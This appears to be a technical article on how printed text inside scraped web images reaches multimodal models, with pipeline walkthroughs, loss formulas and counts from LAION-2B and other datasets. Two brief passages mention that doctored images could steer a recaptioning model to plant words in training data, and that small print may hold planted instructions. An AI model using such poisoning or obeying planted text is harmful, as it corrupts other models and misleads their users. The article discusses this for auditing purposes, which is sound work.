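# Text inside scraped images in multimodal training data

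## How text in a scraped image reaches a model

Multimodal models learn from images and text, and developers gather many of the images by scraping the web. A good share of these images, including book covers, adverts, screenshots, slides and scanned pages, contain text. This text exists only as pixels, so searching or filtering a dataset's plain text (text stored as characters) will not find it. The plain text that comes with a scraped image is its caption, usually the alt text that a web page supplies for screen readers and for when the image fails to load.

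A model can still learn to read text from pixels. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one space so that matching pairs lie close together. They trained it only to match captions with images, using 400 million pairs from the internet, but it also acquired some skill at optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of text in images into characters.

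Whether scraped images contain text, whether a model learns from it, and whether anyone checks it are separate questions. OCR software can answer the first. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran it on LAION-2B, an open dataset of about two billion English image-caption pairs, and found text in more than half of the images (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*). A model may still not learn from the text, because text can be in a dataset without affecting the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Finding out whether anyone checks the text means looking at filters, audits and documentation, since a developer can run OCR on millions of images without reading the words it finds.

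### One flyer, from web page to dataset

Suppose a university web page carries a flyer for a robotics conference. The flyer prints the conference's name, the dates, eight speakers, a registration address and, in small type at the foot, a sponsor's slogan. Its alt text is "robotics conference flyer". *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) documented the pipeline that would collect this image for the dataset of the same name, which has 5.85 billion image-text pairs and includes LAION-2B. The last row below adds what happens when someone trains CLIP on the result, following Radford and colleagues' recipe.

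| Step | Software that handles the caption | Software that handles the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A parser extracts the alt text from metadata files of Common Crawl, a public web archive | None; the parser takes only the image's address |
| Language detection | CLD3, a language detector, labels the alt text as English | None |
| Download | A database stores the extracted data | A downloader fetches the image file |
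| Size checks | A rule drops captions under 5 characters | Rules drop files under 5 kilobytes and very large, redundant or potentially malicious images |
| CLIP filtering | CLIP's text encoder turns the caption into a vector | CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector |
| Tagging | None | Classifiers score the image for sexual content, other inappropriate content and watermarks |
| Training | A text encoder processes the caption, up to 76 tokens | An image encoder processes a random square crop of the resized picture |

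No step transcribes the flyer's text. The language detector runs only on the alt text, so a flyer printed in Polish with an English alt text would go into the English set. The published record for each pair contains the address, the caption, the dimensions, the similarity between image and caption, and the tag scores, but has no field for a transcript. Two of the taggers do analyze the image itself, using CLIP's image vectors, and Schuhmann and colleagues describe one of them, Q16, as covering inappropriate text as well as objects and symbols.

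CLIP filtering does most of the cutting. It removed about 90% of an original 50 billion images. The filter computes a CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between the image vector $f(I)$ and the caption vector $g(T)$:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

English pairs needed a score of at least 0.28 to be kept, and pairs in other languages needed 0.26. The cut-off varies between datasets. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives 0.3 for the earlier LAION-400M. The DataComp benchmark's builders kept the top 30% of CommonPool, its pool of 12.8 billion web pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

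Text in an image raises the CLIP score on average. Lin and colleagues located the text in LAION-2B images, painted it out and rescored the pairs with the CLIP model that LAION had used. Among images with text, the mean score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar regions at random lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damaging the picture. The average pair would still have passed the 0.28 threshold without its text, though by a much smaller margin, and some pairs scored higher once the text was gone. All of these pairs had already passed the filter, so the results are limited evidence about the pairs it rejected.

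### Contrastive image-caption pairs

The first route into a model is contrastive training, the method behind CLIP. Here the cosine similarity serves as the quantity that training changes. The software takes a batch of $N$ pairs, 32,768 in the original work, and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. It then minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s(I_i,T_j)}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s(I_i,T_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s(I_j,T_i)}}\right]$$

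The first fraction compares the right caption for image $i$ with every caption in the batch, and the second compares the right image for caption $i$ with every image. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is learned. It starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100.

If the flyer is in the batch and the image encoder learns to link the printed letters of "robotics" with the word "robotics" in a caption, $s(I_i,T_i)$ rises, and so does the numerator of both fractions. The wrong-pair terms in the denominators barely change, since few of the other 32,767 captions contain that word. With $\alpha$ at its cap, a gain of 0.03 in the cosine multiplies the numerator by $e^3$, about 20. The loss therefore falls, even if the encoder has learned nothing about what a flyer looks like. A word in half the batch's captions would help far less, because it would raise the scores of wrong pairs too.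 The sponsor's slogan offers no such match because no caption repeats it.

Lin and colleagues call a caption that shares at least one word with the text in its image a parrot caption, and measure the overlap as the fraction of caption words that also appear in the image. This fraction is two thirds for the flyer's caption.

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism directly in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They overlaid handwritten digits on photographs, appended the same digits to the captions, and then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. When every image had its own number, both models matched images to captions perfectly, as long as the test pairs also had numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. Adding digits only to the images had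 little effect on retrieval. For CLIP, so did giving every pair the same number, which fits the point about common words.

Text in real images should be a weaker shortcut than a unique number on every picture, and these datasets were small by web standards. Unchanged retrieval also doesn't prove that the encoder kept no trace of the unhelpful digits. But the formula predicts the observed difference between putting digits in both the image and the caption and putting them in only one.

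### Caption generation

CLIP's developers first tried training a model to predict the captions themselves, but they abandoned that approach because the model learned too slowly. Later vision-language models, which take images and text as input and usually answer in text, went back to predicting captions. In a typical design, a vision encoder turns patches of the flyer into vectors, a small network maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model receives them before the caption. The language model's inputs are called tokens, whether they come from the image or the caption.

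Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, an open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, write the loss as

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{\substack{i=2\\ x_i\in\text{Text}}}^{L} w_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after all the tokens before it, and $w_i$ is a weight. The restriction under the sum matters most here. Image tokens occupy places in the sequence and influence every later prediction, but the sum skips them. *Intern-S1* (2025) uses the same formula for a scientific model, and *ACE-Brain-0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other embodied systems, calls the restriction common practice.

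For the flyer, the model therefore has three words to predict. The speakers' names, the registration address and the slogan are never targets, because under this loss a printed word becomes a target only when a caption, a label or nearby text repeats it.

The rule concerns targets, but text in an image can still affect training indirectly when the accompanying text doesn't repeat it. If the word "robotics" in the picture makes "engineering" in the text easier to predict, the loss falls, and the gradient passes back through the image tokens and into the vision encoder if the developer is training it too. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that the loss has no term for keeping image content that the text does not need.

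### Web pages with interleaved images

Other datasets keep whole pages, with paragraphs and images in their original order. Because alt text is short, the paragraphs around a flyer are likely to repeat more of what it says, such as the dates, the venue, and perhaps the keynote speaker.

Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) built OBELICS, an open dataset of this kind, from Common Crawl, with 141 million pages and 353 million images. Here too, separate software handles text and images. One classifier picks out English pages from their text, and another scores the quality of the writing. Paragraph filters then check for repetition, odd ratios of special characters, flagged words associated with adult content, and prose to which a language model trained on Wikipedia assigns low probability. Image filters check size, shape and web address (an address containing "logo" rules an image out),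 and a separate classifier removes pages with pornographic pictures. The dataset also excludes images whose creators had opted out of AI training. Because the paragraph filters operate only on characters, they miss a flagged word printed on the flyer.

The order of images and text also matters, because the model predicts each token using only what came earlier. A flyer at the bottom of a page can't help it predict the paragraphs above. In half of the cases, OPPO's AndesVL team addresses this by moving all of a document's images to the front and leaving numbered markers in their old places (*AndesVL Technical Report*, 2025). The team computes the loss only on text tokens, so moving the flyer changes which words it can help predict, but the model is still trained to predict only text.

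Images help models predict the text around them, and they help more as training scales up. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, trained matched pairs of models at six sizes on plain text, web pairs and interleaved pages. In one model of each pair, they replaced every image token with the same blank. The blanks changed loss on text-only data by no more than about 0.13%, but raised loss on text that accompanied images by 3.35% at the smallest compute budget and 8.09% at the largest. Because blanking an image removes faces, objects and layout as well as print, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from printed words.

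### OCR output as training labels

In the fourth route, a developer runs OCR on the image and trains the model to produce the transcript, so the targets no longer depend on what a web author wrote. The flyer's slogan, its address and the names of all eight speakers can now become targets.

Text detection finds where text lies in an image without reading it, and takes less computation than OCR. Traditional OCR systems use one model to detect regions of text and another to recognise the characters in them. DeepSolo, which Lin and colleagues ran on LAION-2B, outputs both an outline around each piece of text and its characters. It performs poorly on images with more than about 100 separate words, which they estimate make up around 2% of the dataset. A detector alone could flag the flyer as containing text but could not read the slogan.

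To make training data for the model in *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) used the open-source tool PaddleOCR to label the text in images from LAION and from Wukong, a Chinese image-caption dataset. This produced 10 million samples in English and 10 million in Chinese. The OCR data also includes 30 million PDF pages and several million images of charts and chemical formulas. In the final training mix, 70% is OCR data, 20% is general vision data and 10% is plain text. The prompt determines whether the model returns only the words or also their positions. Another 100 million LAION images were used to train the vision encoder, as general data rather than for the text in them.

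The *AndesVL Technical Report* describes a similar method. The team used PaddleOCR to extract text-rich images from LAION-2B, then added open and synthetic OCR data. The report does not give the number of images extracted. Some of the synthetic English text is deliberately meaningless, to reduce the model's tendency to hallucinate. This makes sense because a model cannot guess a nonsense string from context and has to read it.

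Transcripts have more influence on training because they are long. Zhu and colleagues weight each token by $1/\sqrt{l}$ in a sample with $l$ target tokens, so the sample's total weight is $\sqrt{l}$. A 400-token transcript therefore has a total weight of 20, compared with 2 for a 4-token caption.

Labels made this way can also affect models other than the one they were made for. *UniVL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the released DeepSeek-OCR encoder, which had been trained on 20 million scene-text images, for an image generator that reads short instructions drawn inside the picture. The OCR training was not repeated.

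These recipes weaken any claim that developers cannot see the text in their images. For at least 20 million samples, they had it as plain text that an ordinary word filter could scan. Wei and colleagues name the tool and the sample counts they used to label the LAION and Wukong images, but do not say whether they screened the transcripts' content.

### Recaptioning

The fifth route is recaptioning, in which a vision-language model writes new captions to replace those from the web. For the flyer, it might write "A blue poster for a robotics conference in May, listing eight speakers and a registration link". Some of the flyer's printed text is now in the caption, so a model trained on that caption is trained to predict those words, or to match them to the image if the training is contrastive.

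How much of an image's text reaches the caption depends on the captioning model. The model may copy the text exactly, paraphrase it, misread it or leave it out, and the image-caption pair alone doesn't show which. This makes the captioner a point of attack, since anyone who can steer its output with a doctored image can put words into another model's training data.

Using a model to rewrite captions is a well-established practice. The *AndesVL Technical Report* describes using Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, to write new versions of Chinese captions from LAION and two other datasets. The team then used the original and new captions equally often, for about 116 million samples in all. Developers of image generators also rewrite captions. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a recaptioned subset of Re-LAION-5B, the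 cleaned version of LAION-5B released after links to suspected child abuse material were found in the original.

### Methods that predict the image as well

Some training methods don't limit the targets to text tokens, and text-to-image generators are trained to predict the image instead. In *NeoBabel* (2025), the caption comes first and carries no loss. Training hides some of the image tokens and teaches the model to restore them, so the letters of a sponsor's slogan in the image are part of the target even if the caption doesn't mention them.

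Other models predict both text and images. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) studies a design that converts images into discrete tokens and applies one next-token loss to the whole sequence. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the usual loss for text and adds flow matching for images, which trains the model to turn noise into an image representation step by step. *Youtu-VL* (2026) extends next-token prediction to the image tokens of a model meant mainly for understanding images.

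Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIVAS* that training a model to predict only text leads it to discard visual detail that the text does not require. They therefore add to the text loss 0.5 times a loss on visual tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000. In a comparison on half a trillion training tokens, the added loss raised scores from 52.7 to 54.2 on TextVQA (questions about text in photographs) and from 60.2 to 63.4 on DocVQA (questions about documents). But a visual vocabulary built purely to reconstruct images, with no link to language, brought both scores below the text-only baseline. A visual token can capture the overall look of a patch of a flyer but lose the small type, so a model that predicts the token has not necessarily predicted the word printed there.

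*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) departs furthest from the usual pipeline. Its method trains a model directly on images of documents, without extracting their text first. A developer who used only this method would have no transcript to filter unless they made one for that purpose.

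## Counts of text in web image datasets

The largest published count covers LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues ran DeepSolo on 1,985,284,122 images from the dataset and found text in 1,083,896,427 of them, or 54.6%. In 663,600,432 cases, the caption shared at least one word with the text DeepSolo read in the image. These parrot captions make up 61% of the captions for images with text and 33% of all captions in the dataset.

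Lin and colleagues gave different figures for the same count in an early version of the paper. They wrote in the introduction that over 90% of captions share a word with text in the image, and in the conclusion that almost half of LAION-2B's captions repeat text from the image. Neither figure matches the paper's table of results. In the version published at the ECCV 2024 conference, they changed the first figure to over 60% of captions for images with text and the second to almost 30% of all captions.

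### How the matching works

The matching algorithm splits the caption and the OCR output at spaces, discards repeated words, and looks for words that are in both sets. If $C$ is the set of caption words and $O$ is the set of words that the software read in the image, the overlap rate is

$$r=\frac{|C\cap O|}{|C|}$$

Lin and colleagues describe this as an intersection over union, but their pseudocode divides by the number of caption words alone. The flyer's rate would therefore be two thirds whether it contained ten words or five hundred.

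The average rate is 15.4% across all LAION-2B images and 28.2% across those with text. Multiplying 28.2% by the share of images with text gives 15.4%, which is consistent with both figures being averages over captions. If they are, a three-word caption counts as much as a thirty-word one, so "15% of caption words" is slightly loose. Parrot captions would also have an average overlap of 46% (28.2% divided by 61.2%). Most of these captions share only a few words with the image, though some repeat its text almost in full.

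Because OCR misspells words, Lin and colleagues also calculated a fuzzy rate using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. This roughly doubles the overlap, to 30.5% across all images and 55.8% across images with text. The paper's headline claim that about 30% of caption words are printed in the images relies on the fuzzy rate. This rate is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a cut-off for a near match or say whether one counts as a whole word or a fraction of a word. If fractions count, unrelated words that share letters would push the rate up.

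Running the pseudocode as printed would probably produce fewer matches than the paper reports. The pseudocode doesn't change capitals or remove punctuation, so it would treat "Poster:" and "Poster" as different words and the caption "how-to-make-bubbles-that-bounce" as a single word. Yet the paper's examples show that caption matching all six words in its image. The software used for the count probably cleaned the text in ways that the pseudocode leaves out.

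### MMC4 and CC12M

Lin and colleagues repeated the count on two other datasets. MMC4 consists of longer documents with web images placed in them by CLIP similarity. CC12M consists of image-caption pairs selected by rules, without CLIP.

| Dataset | Images examined | Images with text | Exact overlap: all images | Exact overlap: images with text | Fuzzy overlap: all images | Fuzzy overlap: images with text |
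|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 1,985,284,122 | 54.60% | 15.42% | 28.24% | 30.46% | 55.79% |
| MMC4 | 527,156,206 | 50.20% | 2.88% | 5.75% | 15.70% | 31.28% |
| CC12M | 9,230,079 | 37.06% | 6.21% | 16.75% | 15.94% | 43.01% |

The MMC4 and CC12M rows differ from the published tables, where two overlap rates seem to be swapped for each dataset. The overlap across all images should equal the overlap among images with text multiplied by the share of images with text. The figures satisfy this only in the order given here.

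The text that MMC4 assigns to an image is much longer than a typical LAION-2B caption, so the same matching words make up a smaller fraction of it. MMC4's images could therefore contain a lot of text despite the low overlap. CC12M has both less text and less overlap than LAION-2B. One likely reason is LAION-2B's CLIP-score filtering, which favours captions that repeat the words in an image, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the causes.

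Text is common even in images that were not filtered with CLIP. *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023) reports that Amazon's text recognition software found text in about 38% of the photographs in VQAv2, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes. Street signs, shop fronts and clothing labels are enough to put text in a large share of ordinary photographs. A difference of one or two percentage points from the CC12M figure means little, since the two counts used different software.

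### A hand-sorted sample from LAION

A much smaller study provides a check on the LAION-2B count. For *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) hand-sorted 500 random image-caption pairs from LAION by what connected each image with its caption.

| What connects the image and caption | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the two are unrelated | 18 | 3.6% |
| Visual content; the image has no text | 234 | 46.8% |
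| Visual content; the image also has unrelated text | 49 | 9.8% |
| Both visual content and text | 96 | 19.2% |
| Text alone | 103 | 20.6% |

The last three rows add up to 248 pairs (49.6%) with text in the image. The text matched the caption in 199 pairs (39.8%). Maini and colleagues say at one point that about 40% of LAION images contain text, but that figure is the share of images with text that matches the caption.

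For a random sample of $n$ pairs and an observed share $p$, the approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 49.6% ± 4.4 points for images with text and 39.8% ± 4.3 points for images whose text matches the caption. Maini and colleagues also looked at two more random samples of 100 pairs and found shares within two or three points of the originals.

DeepSolo's 54.6% is just above the first range, which could be due to chance or to differences in the samples and in how text was counted. Maini and colleagues ran their experiments on LAION-400M, so their sample may have come from that earlier release. They also didn't record whether the 18 unrelated pairs contained text. They attributed most of these pairs to missing image links, and a placeholder for a missing image could well contain words. If all 18 pairs contained text, the total would be 53.2%. DeepSolo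 may also have detected faint or tiny text that a person sorting images would ignore, or mistaken patterns for letters. Lin and colleagues don't report a manual check of its output on LAION images.

The hand-sorted share for matching text is higher, at 39.8% against 33.4% in LAION-2B. This difference is also outside the sampling error, but the studies measured matches differently. A person can match a stylised title to a caption even when OCR would misread the title, but would ignore a shared "the" that the matching algorithm would count.

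Maini and colleagues' own figures don't support another reason they give for trusting their sample, which is that text-matching software found about the same proportion of matches in the 500 pairs as in the full dataset. By their breakdown, the software removed about 35% of the sample, but in their results for the larger training sets, it removed only 13.6%. They don't explain the difference.

Even so, both studies found text in about half of LAION's images. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure, despite the ten-digit counts.

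### Images that share no word with their caption

Subtracting the images with parrot captions from the images with text leaves 420,295,995 images, which is 39% of the LAION-2B images with text and 21% of the whole dataset. DeepSolo recognized text in each of these images, but none of it exactly matched a word in the caption.

OCR errors inflate the figure of 420 million, so it overstates how many images contain text that a caption filter would miss. If the software reads "robotics" as "robotlcs" and misses "conference", the flyer goes into this group even though its caption repeats both words. A single misread letter is enough when only one printed word is in the caption, and many parrot captions share only a few words with their image.

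Maini and colleagues tested a filter that used the MMOCR software library to read the text in each image and removed image-caption pairs whose text and caption shared five consecutive characters. In their sample, it caught about 170 of the 199 pairs that people had judged to match, or 85%. In the failures they show, the software located the text correctly but misread it. The filter also wrongly removed 11% of the pairs whose text people had judged unrelated to the caption.

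Of the 500 hand-sorted pairs, 49 had text unrelated to the caption. At the scale of LAION-2B, that would be about 195 million images, with a range of roughly 140 to 250 million from sampling error alone. This suggests that a large part of the 420 million images, perhaps half, have text that does relate to the caption. The estimate isn't a direct correction of the 420 million, because a person can see a connection between text and caption even when they share no words, as with a Polish flyer that has an English caption.

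OCR error rates depend on the software and the images. *DocOCR-Eval* (2026) compared OCR tools on documents with known transcripts, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. Two popular open-source tools, PaddleOCR and EasyOCR, scored 0.88 and 0.90 on German forms. On Italian forms from the same collection, PaddleOCR scored 0.34 and EasyOCR 0.74. On another document set, PaddleOCR scored 0.20 and EasyOCR 0.09. Each test used only 50 images, and neither tool was used for the LAION-2B count, but the spread in scores is a good reason not to assume a single error rate for a whole web dataset.

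In their paper on *BLIP-3*, a family of open vision-language models, Xue, Shu and colleagues (2024) found that PaddleOCR transcribed text in large images more completely and accurately when run at high resolution. A count made from shrunken images may therefore find headlines but miss small print.

### Printed words missing from the caption

Even with perfect OCR, the 420 million figure would be wrong for an audit because it excludes every image whose caption repeats one printed word and omits the rest. The flyer, for example, counts as a parrot pair because its caption repeats "robotics" and "conference", but the caption omits the speakers' names and the sponsor's slogan.

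An audit needs the overlap calculated in the other direction, as the share of printed words that are absent from the caption:

$$u=\frac{|O\setminus C|}{|O|}=1-\frac{|C\cap O|}{|O|}$$

Suppose the flyer has 60 different words printed on it. Its caption has an overlap rate of 67%, but 58 of the 60 printed words are missing from the caption, so $u$ is 97%. Even a caption made up entirely of printed words can leave out nearly all of the image's text. Converting Lin and colleagues' published figures for $r$ into $u$ therefore requires knowing how many words each image contains.

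They don't report that number, or the total number of printed words in LAION-2B. Counting the total would also require a slightly different method, because the matching algorithm discards repeated words. Without the total, nobody can compare the amount of text in the images with the amount in the captions, or tell how much text a filter that checks only captions would miss.

DeepSolo reads crowded images poorly, and these errors could have a large effect on a count of words while hardly affecting the share of images with text. Crowded images make up only about 2% of the dataset, or around 40 million images, but at more than 100 words each they would contain over 4 billion words. If the other images with text averaged five words each (a made-up figure, for scale), they would contain about 5 billion words in total.

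Captions are also a biased sample of the text in images. Lin and colleagues found that larger text is more likely to be repeated in the caption. The alt text for an image of a book usually includes the title but not the publisher's small print. Small text may be what matters to someone checking images for personal details, abusive language or planted instructions.

### Which images carry the text

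Text appears in many kinds of images in LAION-2B. Lin and colleagues grouped the images by visual similarity into 4,000 clusters, then merged these into 100 for display. All 100 contained some images with text. In the clusters with the most text, the image-caption pairs with the highest CLIP scores included posters, book covers, adverts, slides and screenshots of television programmes.

Many of their printed examples of parrot captions come from online shops: a tote bag with a joke about the flute, a frosted mug, a box of washing powder, a CD, a concert poster. This makes sense for alt text, since sellers often name a product by copying what is written on it. Because the examples are parrot captions, they are less informative about images whose text the caption ignores. In Maini and colleagues' sample, the unrelated text included website names, and many of the images connected to their captions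 by text alone were book covers.

The evidence for datasets that keep whole web pages comes from small manual checks. Laurençon and colleagues inspected 250 documents from OBELICS. Of these, 30% had images with at least one written word, and 5% had images of structured text such as slides, tables and scanned documents. Watermarks appeared in 3% of documents and logos in 2%. A document can have several images, so the share of individual images with text is probably lower than 30%.

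Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted individual images instead. Their dataset, *OmniCorpus*, has 8.6 billion images from web pages and videos, and they checked 405 from 200 documents in the part taken from Common Crawl. Of these, 32.1% contained at least one written word, 22.7% contained structured text, 8.0% had watermarks and 4.0% had logos. The margin of error on the first figure is somewhat more than 4.5 percentage points because images from the same page tend to resemble each other.

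Structured text appears in about 70% of the OmniCorpus images that contain any writing, but in only a sixth of the OBELICS documents that do. Differences in content might explain part of this gap, but the two teams may also have used the term differently, and Li and colleagues don't define it.

Both manual checks also found less text than the 50.2% that DeepSolo found in MMC4. OBELICS filtered out images with "logo" in their addresses, which would have removed some text. MMC4 uses CLIP to match images with text, which might favour images with writing. People may also overlook small text that software detects. Running DeepSolo on the same 405 OmniCorpus images would take little work and would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

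### Newer datasets

There seems to be no equivalent of the LAION-2B count for any web image dataset released in 2025 or 2026. Existing measurements are narrower in scope.

The largest recent one comes from *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. Its authors ran text detection on 39,149,128 images from the cleaned version of LAION, all at least 1,024 pixels on each side. They gave each image a score based on how much of it the text covered:

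$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_p A_p C_p}{S^2}$$

Here $A_p$ is the area of a detected region of text in pixels, $C_p$ is the detector's confidence in it, and $S$ is the side of the resized square image, 736 pixels. Regions with a confidence below 0.7 don't count. Most of the images had very low scores, but an image can contain text and still score low. A slogan 200 pixels wide and 10 pixels high would add at most 0.004. The measure suited its purpose of removing images with text too small or messy to be useful for training an image generator, but it can't show how many images contain a word or what the words are.

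BLIP3-OCR-200M pairs OCR transcripts with 200 million images from DataComp-1B, a filtered subset of CommonPool. Xue and colleagues don't report what share of DataComp-1B contains text. Dividing 200 million by the size of DataComp-1B would not give a meaningful rate, because 200 million is just the size of the dataset they built. Comparing the transcripts with the original captions would give the missing-word share $u$ for a large sample, but they don't report that comparison.

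The check of 405 OmniCorpus images didn't cover the 3.2 billion images from Chinese websites or the 2.1 billion video frames from YouTube, which together make up most of the dataset. Subtitles and on-screen graphics could make the frames quite different from images on web pages.

Descriptions of recent training mixes mostly count samples that developers chose to teach a model to read. *MindVL* (2025) lists 98 million OCR samples, 16% of the data for the first phase of training. About 14 million of them come from a LAION text set and 33 million from Wukong. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes an OCR collection that is 75% synthetic, alongside web pairs filtered by CLIP score. *NeoMME* (2026) reports that 55% of its training tokens come from text-only sources and 45% from multimodal ones, including documents and OCR data. These accounts don't give the share of ordinary web images that contain text.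 A model whose training data is 16% OCR samples could be trained on just as much text in its captioned images.

The older count is still relevant partly because developers keep reusing the same images. For instance, *Ocean-OCR* (2025) describes a model whose English scene-text images come from LAION-2B. But its developers were building a dataset for reading text, so the 54.6% figure for LAION-2B as a whole doesn't apply to the images they sampled.

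Existing techniques could produce a better count. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) used OCR to sort 980 images from a benchmark, rather than from training data, into four groups: no text; only numbers, symbols or short labels; English words; and mostly text. A manual check of 40 random images found that the software had correctly judged whether English words were present in 39. By this measure, 43% of the images contained English words. The paper also reports that 29.7% of items had a content word from the question or answer options printed in the image. Counting only content words avoids matches on words like "the". When the images were shrunk to 512 pixels, OCR still found English words in 422 of the 423 images that had them. Those images mostly contained short labels, so a web dataset with scanned pages and small print would be a harder test.

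## Filtering and training experiments on image encoders

Researchers have tested how text in web images affects models by altering or filtering the images and then measuring CLIP scores or training new models. Most of this work dates from 2023 and concerns image encoders. The researchers usually wanted encoders that recognise objects and scenes better, and regarded text in images as a distraction.

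### How a CLIP-score threshold favours printed captions

When Lin and colleagues painted out the text in LAION-2B images, the mean CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. It fell to 0.326 in a control that covered similar regions at random. Images with no text to begin with averaged 0.322.

Painting out only the words that the caption repeats lowered the mean score to 0.299, against 0.334 in the matching control, so those words accounted for about 0.035. Painting out the remaining text as well covered more of the picture but lowered the score by only another 0.002, so nearly all of the text's benefit comes from words that the caption repeats.

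LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28, so a difference of 0.035 can determine whether a pair is included. Suppose two images would each score 0.26 against the caption "robotics conference flyer" on appearance alone. One is a photograph of flyers too far away to read, and the other is the flyer with its title clearly printed. If the title adds 0.035, the second pair scores 0.295 and enters the dataset, while the first doesn't. The threshold for a pair whose image contains the words of its caption is then effectively about 0.245.

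That estimate is probably a little high, because every pair in the experiment had already passed LAION's filter, some only because of their text. CC12M's builders didn't use CLIP to select pairs. Painting out all the text in its images lowered the dataset's mean score from 0.302 to 0.291. Only 37% of the images contain text, so the drop is about 0.03 per image with text, assuming the other scores stayed the same, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B. Neither figure subtracts the damage from painting. Text seems to raise scores even in pairs that haven't been filtered with CLIP, so a score threshold will select for it.

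Lin and colleagues don't report what share of LAION-2B pairs would fall below 0.28 if the text were removed from their images. That figure would show how much of the dataset was included because of that text.

The selection could also reinforce itself, because filtering with a CLIP model that recognizes text in images will favor data that trains the next model to do the same. Lin and colleagues tested for this by drawing single words on plain backgrounds and measuring the cosine similarity between each image and the same word as plain text. OpenAI's original CLIP averaged 0.317, while a model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, averaged 0.368 after training on LAION-2B. But LAION-2B is about five times the size of the original CLIP dataset, and scores also rose with size among models trained on unfiltered DataComp pools, from 0.268 with 128 million pairs to 0.338 with 1.28 billion. In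 addition, cosine similarities from different models aren't on a common scale. The feedback loop is plausible, but this comparison can't separate it from the effect of more data.

### What parrot captions do to visual accuracy

Lin and colleagues next drew equal-sized samples from LAION-2B and trained a CLIP model on each, with the same settings. They tested the models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The test was zero-shot, meaning each model picked a category name for each photograph without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

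| Training pairs | Image encoder | Random sample | Images without text | Images with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | ResNet-50 | 20.4% | 22.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 million | ViT-B | 13.1% | 16.2% | 5.2% |
| 12 million | ResNet-50 | 36.0% | 40.9% | 12.9% |
| 12 million | ViT-B | 31.4% | 37.0% | 12.9% |

The pattern holds for both a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B), but it is weaker outside ImageNet. Averaged over the 38 tasks of the DataComp benchmark, the larger ResNet-50 runs scored 35.4% when trained on random data, 37.2% without text and 21.8% with text only.

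Text in the training images lowered accuracy much more when it repeated the caption. In another set of runs, Lin and colleagues used only images that contained text and varied how much of the caption it repeated. With 3 million pairs and no shared words, the ResNet-50 reached 19.3%, close to the 20.4% it reached with a random sample. Accuracy dropped to 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, and to 1.2% when all of them did. With 12 million pairs, the model trained on text that shared no words with the captions reached 34.9%, about a point below the model trained on a random sample.

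A random sample is a weak baseline, though, because about a third of its captions are parrot captions. Training on images with unmatched text scored 3.5 points below the 22.8% from training on text-free images. Some of that gap may come from parrot captions that the OCR software missed.

Results on CC12M support the same explanation. Its captions repeat less of the text in their images, and training only on images with text lowered the ResNet-50's score by 4.4 points relative to a random sample, compared with 13.3 points in LAION-2B. With 3 million CC12M pairs, the model scored 20.5% when trained on a random sample, 20.6% on images without text and 16.1% on images with text.

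The CLIP score was a poor guide to which pairs were useful. Lin and colleagues sorted pairs by how far the score fell when they painted out the text in the image. Pairs whose score fell by 0.3 or more had the highest original scores, averaging 0.376, but the ResNet-50 trained on them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose had originally averaged 0.319, and the model trained on them reached 18.1%.

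These results don't settle whether parrot captions harm a model or just take the place of useful pairs. About 61% of captions for LAION-2B images with text are parrot captions, so a sample of 3 million such images has only about 1.2 million other pairs. At this scale, accuracy depends heavily on the number of useful pairs. In Maini and colleagues' runs on unfiltered LAION data, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 2.6% with 2 million pairs to 7.1% with 4 million and 11.6% with 8 million. Losing more than half of the useful pairs could account for a large part of the drop.

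Maini and colleagues tried to measure the value of each kind of pair separately. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added pairs built to resemble the types in their hand-sorted LAION sample. To imitate a book cover, for example, they printed the right caption on an unrelated picture. They tested the models on ten ImageNet categories and calculated the change in accuracy per million pairs added.

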